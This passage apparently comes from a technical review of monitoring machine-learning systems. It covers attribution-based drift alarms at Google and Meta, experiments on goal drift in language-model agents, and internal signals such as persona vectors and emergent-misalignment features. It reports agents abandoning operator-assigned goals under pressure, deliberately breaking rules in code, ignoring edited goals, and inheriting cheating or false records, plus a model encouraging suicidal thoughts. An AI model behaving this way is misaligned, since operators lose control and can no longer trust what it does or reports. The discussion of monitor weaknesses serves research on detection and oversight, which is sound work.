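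The account doesn't show whether the alert came before the loss of accuracy. F1's fall in importance "was associated with a large drop in the model's accuracy", but no times are given for either. Retraining reportedly eliminated the drop in quality, so some loss had already occurred by then. Most likely, importance and accuracy both fell when F1 disappeared, and the alert allowed Gruia to respond quickly. Taly and Sato credit the alert and the quick fix with protecting users, which is plausible as a claim about shortening harm rather than preventing it.

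The data contained a substitute for F1 in F4 and F6, but the model had not learned to use them well enough to keep its accuracy when F1 failed. It therefore lacked the fallback that produced long leads in the graph experiments. Without it, one would expect attributions and accuracy to fall together.

A count of missing values would presumably have caught this fault too, since the migration reduced the share of cases for which F1 was available. Unlike such a count, attribution also indicates whether a missing feature matters to the model. A team with thousands of features, some of which go missing every day, may ignore alerts that don't make this distinction. Taly and Sato don't report how many other alerts the service sent or how many of them led to a fix. They were also introducing attribution monitoring as a new part of Google's cloud service, so they had little reason to include an incident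 in which it failed.

### Finding the cause of failures at Meta

*Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for personalized advertising at Meta. The system's models predict whether people will respond to an ad, and they keep learning from the responses. Hundreds of data pipelines supply the models' features.

One broken feature can do lasting damage to such a model. Suppose the fault makes the model overestimate interest in a certain ad. The system shows that ad more often, people ignore it, and their responses become training data. The model then learns from ads it would not have shown if the feature had worked.

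Meta detects problems by comparing the number of responses that a model predicted with the number that occurred. If the ratio moves far from 1, engineers look for the cause, and they need attributions only for this step. They compare data from the anomaly with data from the same hour on the previous day, which removes most of the daily cycle. For both sets, they use the same saved version of the model, one that has not trained on either.

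The attribution method is simpler than Shapley values. It replaces one feature at a time with a fixed default and measures how much the prediction changes on a logarithmic scale. A feature's overall importance is then

$$I_j = c_j \times \mathrm{median}\,|w_{ij}|$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the score of feature *j* for case *i*, the median covers only nonzero scores, and $c_j$ is the share of cases with a nonzero score. Missing values take the default and therefore score zero. If a feature has a typical score of 0.5 and is available in 90 percent of cases, its importance is 0.45. If a pipeline fault reduces its availability to 45 percent, its importance falls to 0.225, even though the model treats the remaining cases exactly as before. This measure is therefore partly a count of missing data, weighted by how much the feature matters.

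Each estimate uses 10,000 cases, so comparing around 1,000 features across two periods takes about 20 million runs of the model. The system ranks the features by how much their importance changed, and an expert inspects the top 30.

To test this, the researchers assembled 11 cases of corrupted data, most of them simulated. They compared the ranking with a cheaper one based on changes in each feature's correlation with the prediction:

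| Corruption | Cases | Features corrupted | In top 30 by attribution | In top 30 by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong values in one feature | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Several features set to their defaults | 4 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Items or weights lost from a list | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrupted embeddings | 1 | 2 | 2 | Not tested |

Attribution ranked 15 of 22 corrupted features (68 percent) in the top 30, and correlation ranked 7 of 20 (35 percent) there. Picking 30 of the 1,000 features at random would find about 3 percent. On the ten cases that both methods attempted, attribution found 13 of 20. It also put at least one corrupted feature in the top 30 in every case, while correlation did so in half of them. That may be the more useful result, because features that fail together usually share a cause, so finding one can lead an engineer to the rest.

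All seven features that attribution missed had been set to their defaults. Vishnampet and colleagues explain that the method misses already unimportant features when they fail alongside important ones. This seems acceptable if the aim is to explain a large change in predictions. But a list of features with unusually many missing values should have caught nearly all 14, and the study doesn't compare attribution with such a list. The three cases with wrong values, such as a feature whose values had doubled, are stronger evidence for attribution because a count of missing values would not reveal them.

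All of these figures come from cases in which the researchers already knew something had gone wrong, so they measure diagnosis. They include no period of normal operation in which the system could have raised a false alarm. The system will always produce 30 features to inspect, even if none is corrupted.

Vishnampet and colleagues also tried using attributions for alarms. They calculated importance continuously and compared a recent window with an earlier one. They report "low precision of alerting for feature corruptions" because corrupted features were hard to separate from other kinds of drift. Too many of the alarms did not point to corrupted features, though some of these may have pointed to other real problems. They give no numbers. They kept the continuous calculation because having the attributions ready speeds up diagnosis after another monitor detects a failure.

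This brief negative result is probably the most relevant finding from a live service, because it covers alarms over continuous operation rather than one memorable incident. The models involved keep learning, so the alarms might be more precise for a frozen model in a more stable setting.

### What the success stories leave out

A company is more likely to publish an account of an alarm that caught a failure than of one that didn't. This kind of selection can make even a useless monitor look good. A bank with fifty independent charts, each with a run length of 465 weeks, gets a false alarm about every nine weeks. If its model fails at some unrelated time, the chance of at least one alarm in the three weeks before is

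$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^3 \approx 30\%$$

If ten such banks each had one failure, about three of them could truthfully report that their attributions had given a warning.

Failures that attribution monitoring misses are even less likely to become known. When Zafar and colleagues damaged their test data, some models lost accuracy while the ranking of features by attribution stayed the same. In a live service, a failure like that would produce no alert. The company might eventually discover the problem through complaints or late outcomes, but it would have no particular reason to check whether the attributions had changed.

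The published cases also lean heavily toward broken data, such as the blank anesthesia field and the missing F1. This may well reflect what usually goes wrong. In slides for a 2021 conference of USENIX, an association for computing professionals, a Google engineer wrote that machine learning failures in production are "usually not ML-specific things". The engineer listed badly tested releases, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems. In *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a practitioner recalls that a change to a database query could have caused "close to millions of euros" in damage.

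Teams therefore tend to monitor the data directly. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organizations, mostly in finance and online retail. Six of the groups tracked statistics of their models' predictions, and five tracked statistics of the inputs, such as the share of missing values. The paper's list of everything the groups recorded doesn't include attributions.

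Success at detecting broken pipelines is also weak evidence that a method can detect slower changes. A migration can remove a feature overnight, which causes a large shift in its attribution and leaves little doubt about the cause. A gradual change in borrowers' habits would cause a smaller shift that is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation, and there may be no pipeline to repair. The atrial fibrillation feature is the closest example here of gradual change, and detecting it required true outcomes.

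### The missing count of alarms

A study of attribution monitoring in practice would ideally log every alarm over a long period, record whether each was right, and list the failures that set off no alarm. No such log seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring of all kinds. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 evaluated theirs offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine did so in live production. Changes in attributions received comparatively little attention.

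Many of the unevaluated claims come from vendors' websites. For instance, one monitoring company reports that its product has monitored more than 10 billion predictions, which shows that customers use it but not that its alarms are correct.

Studies of other drift monitors suggest what a log might contain. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found frequent false alarms from PSI when batches had fewer than about 200 cases. This is roughly what one would expect, because with ten bins and 200 cases in each of the two samples, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09, close to the 0.1 that conventionally counts as moderate drift. A correction for testing many features reduced the false alarms but often made real drift harder to detect.

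False alarms also change how people respond to true ones. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes how repeated alerts that require no action reduce engineers' trust, and how some teams ignore or disable their monitors as a result. Even an alarm with a good lead time can therefore be useless if nobody reads it.

A log of 100 alarms could be enough to tell a poor monitor from a good one. If 20 of them were right, the estimated precision would be 20 percent, with a standard error of 4 points. Estimating how many failures the monitor misses would take longer, because serious failures are rare and the company would have to find them some other way.

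The company would also have to decide how to respond to alarms during the trial. At Google, Gruia retrained the model after the alert, so nobody can know how much further its quality would have fallen. A bank could avoid this problem by computing attributions on a past year of applications whose outcomes it now knows, with the alarm limits fixed in advance. It could also run its charts of inputs, missing values and predictions, which take less computation, on the same data and count the failures that only the attributions caught.

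## Experiments on goal drift in language model agents

A language model agent can drift from its task without anything breaking, so there may be no fault to show when the drift began. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this starting point. An agent can do most tasks in several valid ways. Drift begins at step *d* if the agent's steps before *d* match one of these ways, but from *d* onwards the run matches none of them.

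An early warning should come before *d*, though a later one can still help. El Hamraoui and colleagues distinguish drift in which the agent only reads from drift in which it also changes something, perhaps irreversibly. If an agent starts reading the wrong files at step 12 and permanently deletes one at step 20, an alarm at step 15 comes three steps after the drift began but still leaves five steps to prevent the deletion.

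### The stock-trading test

Arike and colleagues measured drift in a simulation in which an agent manages a hedge fund's investments, with each step covering one quarter. The system prompt gives the agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. High-emission stocks grow much faster than low-emission ones, so the agent can't pursue profit and low emissions together.

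In one version, the agent faces 30 quarters of pressure toward the other goal, including news of more successful rivals and emails from unhappy investors, but receives no instruction to change its goal. In another, the researchers use the system prompt to instruct the agent to maximize profit until the fund reaches $5 billion, then to minimize emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasts 2 to 64 quarters, and the researchers score the ten quarters after it.

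They use two scores. *Drift through action* depends on φ, the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that fit its goal. *Drift through inaction* depends on ψ, the share of the final portfolio that is still in stocks that fit the earlier, temporary goal. Both compare the agent with a baseline run that has no pressure and no earlier phase:

$$GD_{\text{action}} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi) \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi - \psi_{\text{baseline}})$$

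Suppose an agent ends the profit phase with $100 million in oil stocks and receives another $100 million over the next ten quarters. Prices don't change, and the baseline agent puts everything into low-emission stocks.

| What the agent does | Action score | Inaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Sells all the oil stocks and buys only low-emission stocks | 0 | 0 |
| Buys only low-emission stocks but keeps the oil stocks | 1 − 100/100 = 0 | 100/200 = 0.5 |
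| Sells half the oil stocks, then puts 120 of the available 150 into low-emission stocks and 30 into oil | 1 − 120/150 = 0.2 | 80/200 = 0.4 |

The scores are better at measuring how much an agent drifted than when it drifted. The action score covers all the quarters so far, so an agent that follows its goal for 29 quarters and then spends its entire budget for the 30th on the wrong stocks scores only about 0.03. The inaction score uses only the final portfolio. Small scores can also arise by chance, because the researchers set negative differences to zero before averaging over runs. If chance differences in φ between paired runs had a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent with no tendency to drift would still have an average score of about 0.04.

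### Results by model and length of run

The table shows the results of two tests. In the first, the agent had profit as its goal and was under pressure, and the prompt only stated the goal. In the second, the agent had low emissions as its goal after a profit phase, and the prompt also told it to ignore the competing goal.

| Model | Action score under pressure | Drift after a profit phase |
|---|---|---|
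| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | None through action in 240 runs, very little through inaction |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Grows with the length of the phase |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Without pressure, almost none through action, but growing through inaction |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial after 16 quarters |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst in one test and the best in the other, so a model's tendency to drift depends on the setting. When the goal under pressure was low emissions, the four models scored only 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent to ignore the competing goal significantly reduced drift in every case. Some of the high scores may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of a brief instruction. A human manager told only to maximize profits might also respond to investors' complaints about pollution.

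The longest profit phase averaged about 91,000 tokens, but length alone seems to have little effect on drift. When the researchers replaced the phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, the models generally drifted much less. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy patterns from their own earlier behavior, although most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. An alarm based on the instruction's shrinking share of attribution would probably also go off in the repeated-token test, where the models drifted little.

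### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the test with newer models. Under pressure alone, all of them stayed at or near zero drift for 30 quarters. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from profit toward low emissions, and let it continue for ten quarters. Their score uses the money in each kind of stock at quarter *t*, so an agent that recovers can return to zero:

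$$GD_t = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{money in stocks that fit the goal} - \text{money in stocks that don't}}{\text{total money}}$$

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drifted behavior. Models that reason before they answer resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered fully. In a harder test, the inherited record included a 32-quarter phase with a temporary goal, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks.

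That pattern is a problem for the simplest monitor, which asks the agent what its goal is. In the experiments by Arike and colleagues, agents' answers at the end of a run agreed well with their drift scores. Here, many agents would have stated their goal correctly while only partly following it.

The researchers also added a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent to put its entire budget, including money already invested, into the best stocks for its goal. GPT-5 mini, which had struggled to follow the goal, then did so perfectly and consistently. It had probably misunderstood whether it was supposed to sell old stocks. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse.

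The pressure test used only one drifted record, so the details of that record may have influenced the results. In a second simulation, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room queue, most models recovered from inherited drift. That task offers fewer possible actions, which may make the right one clearer.

When a new agent inherits drift from an earlier agent's record, its first action may already be wrong, which leaves little time for a warning. A monitor would have to warn of the drift during the earlier agent's run, or check the record before the new agent receives it.

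### Coding agents and current models

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming requests and a rule in the system prompt. After each request, a program checked whether the new code broke the rule. One rule was to skip a repeated security check to save time, while comments in the code gave reasons to keep the check. A second model looked for deliberate violations by GPT-5 mini and found none at the first request, but by the ninth it found them in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke this rule.

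An average over ten runs can make drift look more gradual than it is. If each agent switched abruptly but at a different request, the average would still rise gradually. A study of early warning would need to identify when drift began in each run.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November, covers more recent models. In one group of tasks, the model takes over from a weaker one that has cheated on software tests or written a false record, and must check the work, repair it and tell the team. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98 percent of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra 84 percent, Claude Fable 5.1 70 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 64 percent and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b 7 percent.

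These results show that current models still differ in how they handle cheating they inherit, but the benchmark doesn't directly measure goal drift. A model that never cheats can still fail because it didn't notice or report the inherited cheating. Nobody seems to have published stock-trading results for these models.

### New weights and old context

Behavior can also change because a provider replaces the model. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, partly because the June version was less likely to follow a request to reason step by step. A growing context could not explain the difference, since both versions received the same questions.

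An agent in the middle of a long task may get a new model but keep its old context. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested this by letting one model complete the first part of a series of tasks and another finish it. They compared the second model's habits with those it showed when it had done the whole series itself:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{habit after the swap} - \text{own habit}}{\text{previous model's habit} - \text{own habit}}$$

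Suppose a new model normally checks its work in 60 percent of sessions, but does so in only 25 percent after replacing a model that did so in 20 percent. The shift is (25 − 60)/(20 − 60) = 0.88, so the new model's rate has moved most of the way to the previous model's.

After inheriting the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B in a shopping task, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned its budget and checked its work almost as rarely as the smaller model had. Swaps from a weaker to a stronger model generally hurt performance, even when both histories being compared contained the same successes and failures. Replacing the inherited history with summaries raised Qwen3.5-27B's average success rate from 23.7 to 29.9 percent, still below what it achieved with its own history.

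After an update to a hosted model, agents with long histories may behave more like the old version than agents that start fresh. A company that still has access to both versions can separate the effect of the update from the effect of the history by running each version with the old context and with an empty one.

### Why the onset is hard to date

An action that departs from the goal may be a mistake. Saebo and colleagues found that some agents broke a rule more often over time even without pressure, but the model used to detect deliberate violations found none. The agents may just have failed to follow the rule.

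An agent may also break a rule because it has lost the instruction, which doesn't necessarily mean its objective has changed. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their context with a summary, a process called *compaction*. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, of three rules, on average about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

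*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) studies a related failure, in which an agent acts on outdated information although the current information is in its context. It counts a failure as drift only after excluding all other explanations. Even so, on one dataset two passes by model judges had an agreement of 0.67 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a judge from a different model family reached only 0.37. Where people and the model judges disagreed, the people found less drift.

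Other departures are sensible responses to new circumstances. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators have no agreed criterion for goal drift, and that the flexibility agents need makes drift hard to distinguish from acceptable adaptation. An agent can also fail by not changing its behavior when its assigned goal changes. In another experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift*, the researchers replaced the system prompt after 15 quarters, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A monitor designed to detect changes in behavior would have missed this failure because the agents' behavior stayed the same.

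El Hamraoui and colleagues point out that even an agent that has really left its task can return to it for a few steps and then leave again. It is even harder to tell when drift through inaction began, because an agent that should sell its oil stocks but never does is failing in every quarter.

Researchers could narrow down why an agent left its task by restarting it many times from the same point. If it leaves the task in one of 20 continuations, the original departure was probably a chance lapse, while 19 of 20 would suggest something more lasting. They could then add a sentence that clarifies the goal. If the departures stop, it becomes more likely that the agent had misread the goal, though the added sentence might also correct real drift by reminding the agent of its task.

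### What a study of lead time would need

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, come close to a suitable design. They made 81 runs in which an agent drifts, each paired with a run in which it stays on task. Each pair is identical until a marked step, when an added instruction pushes one run off course. They also gave a second model the task and the agent's actions from about 20 runs and asked it to find where the drift began. It chose the marked step 63 percent of the time and came within one step 84 percent of the time, so the onset is somewhat uncertain even when the drift is deliberately introduced.

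Their monitor uses a language model to compare the agent's actions with the original task. In the version for which they report timing, it detected 78 of the 81 drifts, usually at the onset or about a step later. Only three alarms came early. The design should produce this result because the agent behaves the same way in both runs until the onset, so an alarm before then would be just as likely in the run without drift. The experiment can therefore measure how quickly a monitor detects drift, but not whether it can predict drift.

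To measure lead time, or how long before drift a monitor raises an alarm, researchers need drift that develops without an instruction inserted at a step they chose. They could put many agents under the same pressure and compare those that drift with those that don't. They would have to mark when each drift began without seeing the monitor's output, and count alarms over the same steps in the runs that stayed on task. The runs would also have to be long enough for an alarm to come before the drift, whereas those of He and colleagues averaged eight steps.

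Such a study could be expensive. If the alarm comes first in 60 percent of drifting runs, estimating that share from 30 drifting runs would give a standard error of 9 percentage points. If only one run in ten drifts, researchers would need about 300 runs to get those 30. Most newer models hardly drifted under pressure alone in the stock-trading test, so researchers might have to study weaker models. The warning signs in those models may differ from those in currently deployed models.

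## Tracking what a language model relies on

In a bank's data, the debt column holds debts in every application, so its average attribution means the same thing every week. A language model's input has no such columns. The 500th token may belong to a rule in one conversation and to an error message in another, so an average attribution for token 500 would be meaningless. Szandala and Raczkowski had the same problem with numbered nodes and solved it by grouping edges by their role.

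The output also has to be reduced to one number. A loan model already returns one, but an agent's next action may be hundreds of tokens of code. The usual solution is to use the action's log-probability, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each token.

The computation required is a further obstacle. The obvious method removes one sentence at a time and reruns the model, so it needs one run per sentence. If the context becomes ten times as long, the method needs ten times as many runs, and each run processes about ten times as much text.

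### Four groups of text

Some kinds of text recur in every agent's context: the system prompt, the user's messages, the results returned by tools, and the agent's own earlier text. To score a group *g* at a given turn, we can remove it from the context *C* and measure how much less likely the agent's next action *a* becomes:

$$\Delta_g = \ln p(a \mid C) - \ln p(a \mid C \text{ without } g)$$

Suppose an agent manages a fund, and its system prompt tells it to buy only low-emission stocks. At turn 1 it buys shares in a wind power company, an action to which the model gave a probability of 60 percent. Without the system prompt the probability would have been 3 percent, so the prompt scores ln(0.60/0.03) = 3.0. A group's share is its score divided by the sum of all four. Over 20 turns, the series might look like this:

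| Turn | System prompt | User messages | Tool results | Agent's earlier text | Prompt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 30% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5% |

Between turns 1 and 5, the prompt's share falls from 50 to 30 percent only because the other groups' scores grow. By turn 20, the prompt's own score has fallen too, and removing the prompt would lower the probability of the agent's action only from 60 to 40 percent.

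Shares also stop making sense when a score is negative. If the agent buys wind power stocks despite emails from investors demanding higher profits, the emails might score −0.5, because removing them would make the purchase more likely. A fall to −2 would mean that the pressure was gaining influence while the agent was still buying the right stocks. An early warning should detect this kind of change, so it's better to chart the scores than the shares.

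Once the agent buys oil stocks, the scores are for a different action and are no longer comparable with the earlier ones. We could instead compute attributions for a fixed contrast, such as the log-probability of buying wind power minus that of buying oil. But if we have that contrast, plotting it may be enough. The plot would show the agent shifting toward oil just as early, and attribution would then be useful mainly for finding out why.

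### Why a falling share may be harmless

Suppose the agent writes "buy only low-emission stocks" in its notes at turn 2. The goal is now in two places, and the agent follows it if it can read either one. Removing both would reduce the log-probability of the right action by 3, but removing only one changes nothing. How much credit the system prompt keeps depends on the method:

| Method | Score for system prompt | Score for notes |
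|---|---|---|
| Remove one group at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Add groups in the order they appeared | 3 | 0 |

The system prompt scored 3 before the agent wrote the note, so its score falls sharply under the first two methods even though the agent is as committed to its goal as before. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) uses a version of the third method, scoring each part of an agent's history by how much the action's likelihood changes when that part enters the context. That scoring would avoid the false alarm here. Another remedy is to group all statements of the goal together, wherever they appear.

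Some actions also have little to do with the goal. If an order fails because of a misplaced decimal point, the model's next step depends almost entirely on the error message.

A prompt's influence fades even when there is no task to drift from. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave language models pairs of different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and measured the difference between the models' internal states as they read on. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as

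$$t^{-\alpha}, \quad \alpha \approx 0.55 \text{ to } 0.7$$

where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt. Between 100 and 1,000 tokens, it would therefore fall to between 20 and 28 percent of its earlier size. Xiang also proves that the difference eventually vanishes under certain conditions, but the bound is too loose to say anything about texts of this length.

The outputs show a similar pattern. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had a model write roughly 1,000 short poems, then recalculated each token's probability as if the user had asked the model to rate the poem instead of writing it. On their fitted curve, the average difference in probability was about 4 percentage points at the tenth token and 2 points at the hundredth. As the poem gets longer, its own text increasingly determines the next word. The difference shrank in all five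 models they tested, but in two of them it did not disappear.

Fading can be harmful, though. When Xiang made models pay extra attention to the prompt, they followed its instructions better but also began to echo them. Low reliance on the system prompt could cause trouble if the operator later edits it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, two models kept pursuing their old goal after such an edit. Checking the prompt's score before the edit might have shown that they were relying mostly on their own history.

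### ContextCite and its successors

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores many sentences without removing each in turn. It deletes about half of the sentences at random, records how likely the model's original response still is, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts this likelihood from which sentences were present, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients are the attributions. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

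To check the scores, the researchers deleted new random sets of sentences and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. On three tasks, ContextCite with 32 runs did at least as well as the alternatives. One alternative, averaging the model's *attention weights* (which determine how much it draws on each earlier token), worked nearly as well for one model but badly for another. ContextCite also ranked a malicious instruction hidden in the context as the most influential sentence in more than 95 percent of tests, so attribution can reveal when a piece of text suddenly dominates the model's output.

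Attention weights are more useful for attribution when some count for more than others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, which learns a coefficient for each *attention head*, one of the many components that compute these weights. Learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, each attribution takes less than half the time of a single run and is about as accurate as methods that need dozens of runs. ContextCite needs 32 runs per response, so AT2 takes less computation overall after about 2,000 responses, or 20 agent runs of 100 turns each. AT2 can also attribute an answer to the model's own written reasoning. The tests used documents and reasoning questions, so they don't show how well the coefficients work in an agent's much longer context.

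Four groups take less computation than 98 sentences. They have only 16 combinations, so exact Shapley values take 16 model runs per turn, or 1,600 over 100 turns.

All these methods need access to the model's probabilities or its internal workings, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, therefore use a small open model as a stand-in. It reads the agent's history and action, and they measure how sensitive its preference for that action over an alternative is to each part of the history. They tested this on questions such as which policy led an agent to cancel a booking. The ranges cover three stand-in models:

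| Method | Correct source ranked first | Runs per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 37–42% | 64 | 9.9–16.0 |
| Remove one part at a time | 32–45% | 41 | 9.6–12.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 38–57% | 2, plus one backward pass | 2.1–2.8 |

The new method was much faster, but with one of the three stand-ins it ranked the correct source first less often than either of the others. "Correct" here means the source that an automatic labeling process picked and human reviewers checked, which may differ from what influenced the agent. ContextCite aims to measure influence, so this test puts it at a disadvantage.

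A more basic limitation of stand-ins as early warnings is that their scores depend on the agent's model only through the transcript. A change inside the model can't affect the scores until it changes something the agent writes or does. Stand-ins might still detect a change in the agent's notes before the agent breaks a rule.

### Persona vectors in conversations

With access to a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, researchers can look for signs of a trait directly. Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *persona vectors* for this purpose in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a persona vector is the difference between two averages, one over answers that show a trait and one over answers that don't:

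$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Suppose activations consisted of just two numbers, averaging (3, 1) in malicious answers and (1, 1) in ordinary ones. The vector is then (2, 0), so only the first number affects the score. A new answer with activations of (2.5, 4) would score 2.5, closer to the malicious average of 3 than to the ordinary average of 1. This score can be plotted turn by turn without extra runs of the model.

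The score measures whether the trait is present in the activations, not how much it contributes to the output. For example, a model might represent malice because it is summarizing a crime novel. Measuring contribution requires *steering*, or adding or subtracting the trait's vector to see whether behavior changes. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding the vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy brought out bad behavior, and subtracting them suppressed it.

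The vector can be hard to obtain for the best-behaved models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes an open model that refused to produce malicious examples, so there was nothing to average. The researchers had to extract the vector from a modified version of the model that refused less, then transfer it to the original.

The best evidence on timing comes from a related measure. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, took three open models and subtracted each model's average activations when playing roles, such as ghosts and pirates, from its average activations when answering as usual. The result is a direction, and a model's position along it shows how far the model has moved from its normal character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to normal when helping with code or writing. They moved away when the user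 was emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, a model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

To test whether the score predicts harm, Lu and colleagues had the models answer a harmless question in one of 275 roles, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The score in the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second. It therefore gives one turn of warning, but explains only 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Models that stayed close to their usual character very rarely gave harmful answers, but those that moved away from it often remained harmless too. For example, models playing an angel and a demon moved about equally far, but the demon gave more harmful answers. An alarm based on this score would miss few failures of this kind but give many false warnings.

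The direction contributes to behavior. Limiting how far activations could move along it reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60 percent, with no loss of ability on the benchmarks used.

However, the score seems to follow the conversation more than any gradual change in the model. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the score, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how much the score changed from the previous turn. A control chart would therefore need separate baselines for different kinds of conversation, or it would raise false alarms whenever a user changed the subject.

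The user's messages alone may also provide much of the warning. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) compares each message sent to a coding agent with a few sample texts and reports an AUC of 0.92 for distinguishing ordinary requests from those that resemble known problems. The method needs no access to the model, but it can't show whether the model has changed.

### Persona features after fine-tuning

The clearest case of an internal signal that changed before a behavioral test result did comes from training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o.

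They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after the extra training and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed them. As with persona vectors, activation measures how strongly the feature is present, while steering tests how much it contributes to the model's behavior.

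Next, the researchers trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. With only 5 percent bad examples, the feature was substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Malicious answers appeared at 25 percent for health advice and at 75 percent for code.

This result is promising because it shows that the feature is more sensitive than the behavioral test. That may be partly because an average activation can rise slightly, while the test counts only answers that cross a threshold for malice. A graded behavioral score might have narrowed the gap. The result doesn't show that the feature changes earlier in time, because each mixture produced a separate model, and the one trained on 5 percent bad data was not an earlier stage of the one trained on 75 percent.

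The choice of test also matters in another of their experiments. A model trained to cheat on programming tasks also scored zero on the main misalignment test while the toxic persona feature became more active. But other tests showed that the model had already become more deceptive, which the main test missed.

The researchers also chose the feature after seeing which models were misaligned. Someone watching all 2.1 million features for an unknown problem, with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand per feature, would get about 2,100 false alarms per check. But when Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the training examples, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were among the top 100, few enough for a person to inspect. That person would still need to know what bad behavior to test for to decide which of the 100 mattered.

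Later work supports the causal part of the account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with just one of them made as many as 62 percent of its answers misaligned. The timing is less certain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests, as a next step for its own measures, tracking internal measures and behavior together throughout training and comparing the results with harmless training runs. This could show whether the internal measures or the behavior changes first.

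Tracking a model through training also requires a direction that keeps its meaning as the weights change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors at successive stages of a model's initial training and added each to the same finished model. The earliest vectors for evil had inconsistent effects, but those extracted from about 2.9 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens onwards reliably increased malicious answers. A fixed vector may therefore remain usable over a long stretch of training, although the size of the effect varied almost threefold between stages.

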